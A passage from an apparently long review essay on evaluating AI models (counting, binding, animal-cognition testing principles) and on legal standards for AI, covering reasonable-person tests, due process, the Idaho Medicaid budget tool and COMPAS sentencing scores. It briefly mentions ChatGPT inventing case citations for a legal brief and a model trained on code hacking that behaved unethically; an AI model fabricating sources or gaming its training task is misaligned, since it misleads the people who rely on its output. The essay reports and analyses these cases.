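CLIPScore, a common automatic measure of how well a picture fits its prompt, also cuts off the text after 77 tokens. It ranked Stable Diffusion XL first and DALL-E 3 last, the reverse of human judges' ranking. When people checked the pictures detail by detail, DALL-E 3 scored 85.6 out of 100, Imagen 77.3 and Stable Diffusion XL 69.8. The original photographs scored 91.7, so even a perfect picture would have lost points.

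### Lessons from research on animals

In *Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) argue that people who test large language models (LLMs) should adopt five principles that animal researchers developed to avoid mistakes like the one people made about Clever Hans. Hans was a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof in the early twentieth century. Psychologists found that he was responding to tiny movements his owner unknowingly made.

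1. Design controls as if you were trying to prove yourself wrong. Chimpanzees in one study chose the picture that matched a sample more than 90 per cent of the time. Further tests revealed that they had memorised 17 separate rules and had not learned to match in general.
2. Vary the materials. A monkey that seems to count dots may be comparing the total amount of black, and if the experimenter holds that constant, the size of each dot gives the answer away. Brannon and Terrace needed seven sets of pictures to rule out such shortcuts. The number of pictures matters too: pigeons memorised answers when there were 24 and switched to a general rule when there were hundreds.
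3. Study how a subject fails, as well as whether it does. Researchers should also prefer the simplest explanation of the behaviour, such as a learned association, before crediting a subject with reasoning.
4. Separate behaviour from mechanism. Adult meerkats give injured prey to young pups and do so less as the pups grow. Biologists can call this "functional teaching" without claiming that the adults know what the pups know. Rane and colleagues suggest similar wording for LLMs that pass tests of reasoning about other minds.
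5. "Meet the organism where it is". Nobody should judge a fish by its ability to ride a bike. For an LLM, this means writing prompts carefully and allowing for its lack of physical experience.

Strict controls make researchers less likely to credit a model with a concept it lacks, and fair conditions make them less likely to miss a concept it has.

The version submitted to the conference, *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*, includes a case study of GPT-4o on transitive inference, the ability to infer that A beats C from the facts that A beats B and B beats C. Researchers have studied this ability in animals including rats and wasps. The table shows how GPT-4o's accuracy fell as the team removed familiar cues.

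| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short chain of three or four items | 100% |
| Animals in their true order of size | 97% |
| Random strings of characters | 92% |
| Animals in the reverse of their true order | 78% |
| Trial and error, with no comparison words | 40% |

In the trial-and-error version, the researchers chose seven unrelated words and gave them a hidden order. GPT-4o saw two words that were adjacent in that order, picked one, and was told whether it was right. It learned each pair within three to five attempts. But when it had to choose between words it had never seen together, such as the second and the sixth, it did no better than chance. The team concluded that GPT-4o has no general ability to make transitive inferences.

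The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. The feedback on neighbouring pairs doesn't show that all seven words form a single ranking. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper beats rock and scissors beat paper, but scissors do not beat rock. A model that reasons well about rankings could therefore fail because it didn't realise the words were ranked. Some psychologists also explain animals' success on such tasks by simple associative learning. If they are right, an animal could pass without making an inference. By the paper's own principles, neither the models' failure nor the animals' success settles whether they have the concept.

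Rane and colleagues also discuss the view that LLMs depend so much on language, and on such huge amounts of data and computing power, that comparing them with animals is pointless. They reply that animal minds are extremely diverse too, yet researchers have found methods that work across them. They concede that the results for LLMs may be less interesting than they expect. Their argument is a good reason to use these methods on LLMs, but a weaker reason to assume that equal scores from a wasp and an LLM mean the same thing.

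### How models performed in 2026

Models from 2024 are a poor guide to how well current ones count. In *Visual Enumeration Remains Challenging for Multimodal Generative AI* (2024), GPT-4V gave the right number for 73.9 per cent of pictures with up to ten objects. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Jia, Geng and colleagues measured the largest number of dots that each of nine newer models could count with at least 80 per cent accuracy. It was 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5, and between 3 and 7 for the other six. On photographs of two to ten objects, the models' accuracy ranged from 59 to 92 per cent. The researchers ran the models at low reasoning effort where they could, so these figures may understate what the models can do.

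The researchers also gave the models some of the aids that children use, including a tool for placing a numbered tag on each object. If the models understood counting and lacked only a way to point at objects, the tags should have helped. The tags improved accuracy on the small-number photographs for four of the nine models, and only one of those gains was statistically clear. However, several models placed the tags inaccurately, so poor pointing may still have hidden some ability to count.

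A better test of the concept is whether a model gets the same total when it counts in the opposite direction. Reversing the order changed the answers of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, 51.5 percentage points more often than repeating the count did. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the difference was 0.7 points.

Image generators have done worse. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (2025) tested 15 generators on drawing one to fifteen apples, and each got between two and seven of the fifteen numbers right. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) found that when prompts used number words from 12 to 30, the number of objects drawn by three open generators only loosely matched the number requested. Those three generators date from 2023 and 2024, so their results are not evidence about the newest systems.

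The evidence on binding is also incomplete. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) describes vision models as markedly worse at binding than the brain, but the studies it cites for this date from 2023 to 2025. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding* (2025), models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to chance at inferring relational patterns with more than five objects.

Newer models do much better on a related test of sameness and difference. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed models two pictures with the same made-up name and the same pattern, such as small-large-small. The models then had to give that name to either a picture of new objects in the same pattern or a picture of familiar objects in a different pattern. Young children tend to choose the familiar objects, while adults tend to choose the pattern. GPT-5.4, Claude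 Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the pattern every time, but GPT-5.4 scored 82.5 per cent when the shared relation was equality of number.

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the pattern in 43 per cent of trials, and in all of them once the prompt included "Let's think step by step". Without that sentence, the test would have suggested that the model could not grasp the relation. Minegishi and colleagues also looked inside open models and found that earlier layers group the pictures by their objects and later layers by their pattern. When a model answers directly, its choice depends on which grouping dominates. Step-by-step reasoning reaches the same answer without depending on the components that produce the pattern choice in direct answers, so identical choices can have different causes.

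These gains show that at least some multimodal models can count to ten and match relations, but not why the 2024 models failed. Newer models differ from older ones in size, data and training, so they may have gained a new concept or may simply be better able to use one that the older models already had. Gupta and colleagues could separate the two explanations because they changed only the training method.

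The remaining errors are just as hard to interpret. Gemini 3.7 Flash counted the dots correctly in every picture in a set with up to 60 dots, but counted the objects correctly in only 52 per cent of photographs with 8 to 80 objects. Jia and colleagues found that models counting crowded scenes mostly err by skipping objects, also a common mistake among children who already know how to count.

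## Legal standards for AI behaviour and AI decisions

In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane argues that researchers should study what kinds of mistakes a model makes as well as how many. Two systems could each be wrong 1 per cent of the time, but users might expect and correct one system's mistakes and never think to look for the other's. A person could also miss an apple in a crowded picture, for example, so someone checking a model's work would know to look for that mistake. Rane mentions two lawyers whom a Manhattan judge fined for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. A human assistant might have missed a relevant case, but would have been very unlikely to invent several.

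Rane proposes that developers aim for AI that behaves as a reasonable person would in the same circumstances. American courts already judge people by this test, the reasonable person standard, in nearly every area of law. Rane thinks the way courts judge people is a good place to start because models increasingly do work that only people used to do.

The test is a standard, which lawyers distinguish from a rule. A rule, such as a 25-mile-per-hour speed limit, is specific and applies whatever the circumstances, while a standard, such as a ban on driving too fast in bad weather, depends on context. Rules are often easier to apply, but nobody can write down in advance what a reasonable person would do in every situation.

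Reasonable behaviour can differ from average behaviour. The average driver may occasionally text at the wheel, but a reasonable one wouldn't take that risk. A model that perfectly copied typical human behaviour would therefore not meet a standard of reasonableness.

### Reasonable listeners and reasonable actors

Rane explains the standard through court cases, starting with contracts. In Embry v. Hargadine, McKittrick Dry Goods Co. (1907), an employee named Embry told the company's president that he would quit unless he had a contract for the next year. The president told him to carry on, that he was all right and shouldn't worry. Embry stayed, and the company later fired him. The president said he had only meant to put the question off. The court ruled that a reasonable person could take the president's words as a promise, whatever he had meant by them.

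Rane expects the same approach to work for AI. It is hard to say what a model "intends", so disputes will depend on how a reasonable person would understand its output. A Canadian tribunal has already held an airline liable for false information from its chatbot.

In Raffles v. Wichelhaus (1864), two parties agreed on a shipment of cotton aboard a ship called Peerless. Two ships had that name, and each party had a different one in mind. The court found both readings equally reasonable and refused to enforce the contract. Rane suggests a similar allowance for ambiguous output from language models, and thinks researchers could help define when a model's words are clear enough to rely on.

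Vaughan v. Menlove (1837) is a case in tort law, which covers harm that one person causes another. A man built a haystack on the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly warned him that it was a fire hazard, but he said he would chance it and built a chimney inside. The haystack caught fire and burned down the neighbour's property. The man argued that he was not intelligent enough to have foreseen this, but the court still held him to the care of a reasonable person. Rane concludes that developers cannot excuse the harm a model does by pointing out that models often behave erratically.

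These cases apply the reasonable person standard to different people, a distinction Rane does not draw. In Vaughan, the court asked whether the defendant had acted as a reasonable person would. In Embry, it asked how a reasonable listener would have understood the president's words, not whether the president had behaved reasonably. The contract cases therefore help settle when people may rely on what an AI system tells them, but they give developers less guidance on how the system should behave.

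Rane also uses contracts to connect the law with concept alignment. In Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon (1917), a fashion designer tried to get out of an exclusive deal with her agent on the grounds that he had never explicitly promised to market her designs. Judge Cardozo held that the deal implied such a promise. He could infer what both people had assumed, but Rane thinks nobody can yet do this with a language model. In Muscarello v. United States (1998), the justices disagreed about whether someone "carries" a gun that is in their car. They could argue about that word because they agreed on the meanings of many other words.

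Embry fits this connection poorly because the court did not need to know what the president had in mind. A court could likewise decide what a chatbot's promise means without knowing anything about the chatbot's concepts. Shared concepts would be more useful earlier, in preventing misunderstandings like the one over the Peerless.

The paper covers other areas of law more briefly. In United Novelty Co. v. Daniels (1949), a young man was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline near a lit heater. A rat ran out of the machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back in, and the machine exploded. The court held the company liable because an explosion was foreseeable, even if the rat's part in it was not. Rane argues that erratic behaviour by AI is a foreseeable risk in the same way. But "something unexpected may happen" is much vaguer than "gasoline may explode", and if foreseeing so vague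 a risk were enough, almost any harm would count as foreseeable.

In product liability cases, courts ask whether a product is as safe as ordinary consumers expect, and whether its maker could have used a reasonable alternative design. In criminal trials, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. When a Nevada judge told jurors that this standard meant about 7.5 on a scale of zero to ten, the state's supreme court reversed the decision. Rane similarly doubts that a small set of metrics can capture reasonable behaviour. Courts judge a police officer's use of force by what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done, and Rane asks whether police can reasonably use predictive algorithms at all.

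### Who decides what is reasonable

Rane acknowledges that ideas of what is reasonable change over time. A century or two ago, for example, people would have thought it unreasonable for a woman to be a lawyer. These ideas also vary by place. An American-built system that looks for poachers in drone footage of African parks may not distinguish poachers from farmers protecting their livestock. Rane wants developers to involve local communities early, but that doesn't settle which standard to use when communities disagree.

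Lawyers have not settled the question even within one legal tradition. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, describes a two-century debate over whether the reasonable person reflects how people behave or how they ought to behave. Critics suspect that the reasonable person tends to resemble the judge. In Leonard v. PepsiCo, which Rane also discusses, a judge ruled that no reasonable person would take a television advert as a genuine offer of a fighter jet for Pepsi points. Pepsi had aimed the advert at teenagers, and the judge had only her intuition about how teenagers would understand it.

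Arbel proposes using language models to estimate what ordinary people think, and repeated three published studies of lay judgement in nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Each decision used a fresh session so that the model couldn't adjust its answers to fit earlier ones. Like the people in the original studies, the models judged negligence more by what others do than by weighing costs and benefits. They also rated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair. They were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters.

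These results support Rane's suggestion that models may already have the building blocks for a human-like understanding of reasonableness. However, a model that can predict what people would call reasonable will not necessarily act reasonably. The negligence result is also a problem for Rane's account, because if ordinary people judge care largely by what others do, their idea of "reasonable" is closer to "average" than Rane allows.

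A human standard may also be a poor fit for systems with different abilities. Rane exempts systems that only play Go or predict protein structures, which are valuable because they find solutions people would not. Rane treats the human standard as a minimum for systems that affect the public, but a minimum is little help when a system can do much more than a person. For example, a busy doctor might reasonably miss an old allergy in a long medical record, but that excuse does not apply to a system that can read the whole record in a second. Courts could ask what a reasonable machine would have done, much as they ask about a reasonable police officer, but they could not answer from their everyday knowledge of people.

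Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, tested a reasonable-person prompt but does not cite Rane's paper. Kolář trained a small language model on a code-hacking task that can make models behave unethically in general. During training, the model also reviewed its own answers and learned to prefer better alternatives, judged by one of four criteria: Asimov's three laws of robotics, those laws plus one protecting humanity, the teachings of Jesus, or the conduct of a reasonable, law-abiding person. The choice of criterion made a negligible difference. This suggests that the wording matters little for preventing gross misbehaviour, but Kolář measured alignment by having a larger model score answers to 24 harmless questions, which is too coarse to test the finer judgements courts make about promises and precautions.

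### Due process and the Idaho budget tool

Rane's second legal paper, *AI's Growing Due Process Problem*, concerns government decisions about people. The US Constitution forbids federal and state governments from taking away anyone's life, liberty or property without due process, which generally means notice of the reasons, a chance to contest them and a neutral decision-maker. Rane argues that AI in its current form cannot guarantee due process, so nobody should use it to make decisions that require it.

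Legal scholars had warned about automated scoring more than a decade earlier. Rane writes that the problem with the older tools was that the public could not see how the scoring worked. Modern AI adds a more basic problem, because even its developers cannot fully explain its decisions. If they disclosed everything they know, the person affected still would not learn the reason for the decision. A chatbot can produce an explanation, but Rane warns that it may be false and that its words may not mean what people think they mean.

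Rane relies mainly on two court decisions. In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a case in Idaho's federal district court, adults with developmental disabilities challenged cuts to their Medicaid budgets. An assessor recorded each person's needs on a form, and software turned the answers into a budget. For one plaintiff, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and adjusted for other needs.

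The state's health department started with 3,512 records, but so many were wrong or incomplete that it built the tool from only 733. One record listed a budget of $24 million. A programme manager estimated that about 15 per cent of participants might need more than the tool gave them, and Rane uses this figure. Another official put it at up to 10 per cent. The department knew it should recalibrate the tool every year but had not done so. Before the department abolished human reconsideration of the tool's figures, 62 per cent of budgets went up on review.

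Appealing was also difficult. The department did not explain why it had rejected an initial appeal, and nobody had defined the "health and safety" test that participants had to meet. They could not use the booklet containing their assessment scores as evidence at the hearing, because its publisher wanted to keep it confidential. Almost 39 per cent had no legal guardian or conservator to help them.

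The court held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property, which violated due process. It ordered the department to plan how to improve and regularly test the tool, define the health and safety test, let participants use the relevant parts of the booklet, and make sure each had a suitable representative. It did not ban the tool.

Rane calls this one of the few cases in which people made real progress, but the remedy has been slow. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents the participants, says on its page *K.W. v. Armstrong*, updated in November 2025, that the state still had no fair replacement despite a 2016 settlement. The court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work. The ACLU of Idaho also reports that a judge in the same case refused to let the state withhold from participants the manual for a different assessment tool throughout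 the process.

### Risk scores in sentencing

Rane's other main case is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016 (her text misdates it to 2018). Loomis pleaded guilty to trying to flee a police officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending by comparing a defendant with a group of similar people. Loomis scored high on all three risk scales, and the judge mentioned this when ruling out probation.

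Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and would not disclose how the tool weighted different factors. The tool's developer had said he did not design it for sentencing, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes. The Wisconsin Supreme Court still decided 7–0 that using the score had not violated due process. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report and argue that the scores were wrong. The sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence and said it would have been the same without COMPAS.

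The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and it required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports must also warn judges that the weighting is secret and that some studies question whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.

Rane doubts that warnings protect anyone, because judges can ignore them. Rane also argues that if the score doesn't affect sentences, courts have no reason to use a biased tool, and if it does, the defence should be able to examine it. The first claim is too strong, since evidence can be useful in general without changing the result in a particular case. But a score that is useful in general will still change some sentences, and for those defendants Rane's second claim is persuasive.

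Rane compares AI with Coca-Cola to show that companies can keep some secrets and still inform the public. The company guards its formula but must print the ingredients and nutritional information, which has helped researchers study the health effects of high-fructose corn syrup. People can also refuse to drink soda, whereas they often cannot refuse an AI decision or even find out about it. The comparison supports disclosing what kind of model an agency uses, its data and its error rates. Those disclosures would not have given Loomis what he wanted, because he already knew some of the inputs from the 21 questions and was asking how the tool combined them.

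### Secret formulas and unexplainable models

The Idaho case is weak evidence for Rane's claim about models that nobody can explain. The tool added and subtracted dollar amounts, and once the plaintiffs had the details, experts on both sides could argue about how to fix it. Its main faults were bad data, a lack of testing and a secretive appeals process. Loomis is also a poor test of the claim, because Northpointe's secrecy kept outsiders from knowing whether COMPAS was hard to explain.

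Rane could reply that if a simple formula can violate due process, an unexplainable model is even more likely to. This is plausible for notice, since the Idaho court required enough detail for participants to prepare a response. But the court wanted to know which of a person's scores had changed and what the assessor had relied on. It did not require a full explanation of what caused the decision, and courts do not ask human officials for one either. An agency could sometimes provide similar information about a complex model by rerunning it with last year's answers, although this would not show that the model treated those answers soundly.

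The Idaho court also followed the balancing test from Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), which Rane does not discuss. Under this test, courts weigh the private interest at stake, the government's interest (including cost), and the risk of a wrong decision together with the likely value of extra safeguards. The process someone is due therefore depends on the decision. Rane's demand that AI "guarantee" due process is stricter than this test, and the Idaho court said it was "not requiring perfection".

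In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), law professor Brandon Garrett and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin propose a more targeted remedy. They want criminal courts to adopt a presumption in favour of "glass box" systems, whose workings people can fully understand, and to make the government justify any exception. They agree with Rane that secrecy is dangerous. In one of their examples, a federal judge ordered New York City to disclose the code of its DNA-analysis software, accuracy problems came to light, and the software went out of use.

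Garrett and Rudin disagree with Rane about whether interpretable models are less accurate. Rane writes that large, opaque models perform better, so developers have not followed Rudin's earlier advice to use interpretable ones. Rane sees a similar trade-off between simple and complex decision trees. Garrett and Rudin call this trade-off a myth. They argue that interpretable models can be more accurate, particularly in criminal justice, where the data contain many errors that people can catch only if they understand the model.

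Rane and Garrett also differ on remedies, though less than the main claim of Rane's paper suggests. That claim rules out "AI in its current form", whereas Garrett says in Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026) that governments can choose interpretable, well-tested AI. But Rane also writes that banning statistical tools makes no sense, and that plain-English explanations of simple models might let people contest the models' decisions. The paper therefore makes a better case against opaque models than against AI in general.

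*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) proposes checking an agency's explanations against formal versions of the legal requirements, because an interpretable explanation may still be legally inadequate. In Idaho, for example, anyone could have followed the arithmetic without knowing what "health and safety" meant.

Rane considers the alternative views that strong trade secrecy protects innovation, that even biased tools are faster and less problematic than judges, and that warnings make biased tools acceptable. On the last point, Rane knows of no comprehensive study of whether judges can avoid being swayed by a biased score. Rane also describes a gap in awareness between AI researchers and lawyers, which may reflect a view that the issue is too minor to address.

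*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) makes a fuller case for AI over existing human procedures. Officials with huge caseloads already send boilerplate notices that few recipients understand, and AI could help them write better ones and decide more consistently. When a court orders an agency to fix an algorithm, the correction applies to every case the system handles. The years of delay in Idaho are a reason for caution about that last advantage, but comparing AI with actual officials is fair, and Rane gives that comparison little attention.

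Rane ends by setting researchers five tasks:

1. Show with evidence when and how AI decisions threaten due process and other rights.
2. Work out how much information outsiders need to examine a model properly, and develop ways to do so that preserve some commercial secrecy.
3. Find simple ways to explain a model's decisions to ordinary people, and say clearly when no explanation is possible.
4. Give courts understandable technical arguments against sweeping secrecy.
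5. Identify decisions that AI should not take over from people, and explain why.

The second task is particularly important for defendants like Loomis. Until researchers can say how much information is enough, courts have little basis for deciding whether the defence needs only a list of questions and answers or the weights as well.
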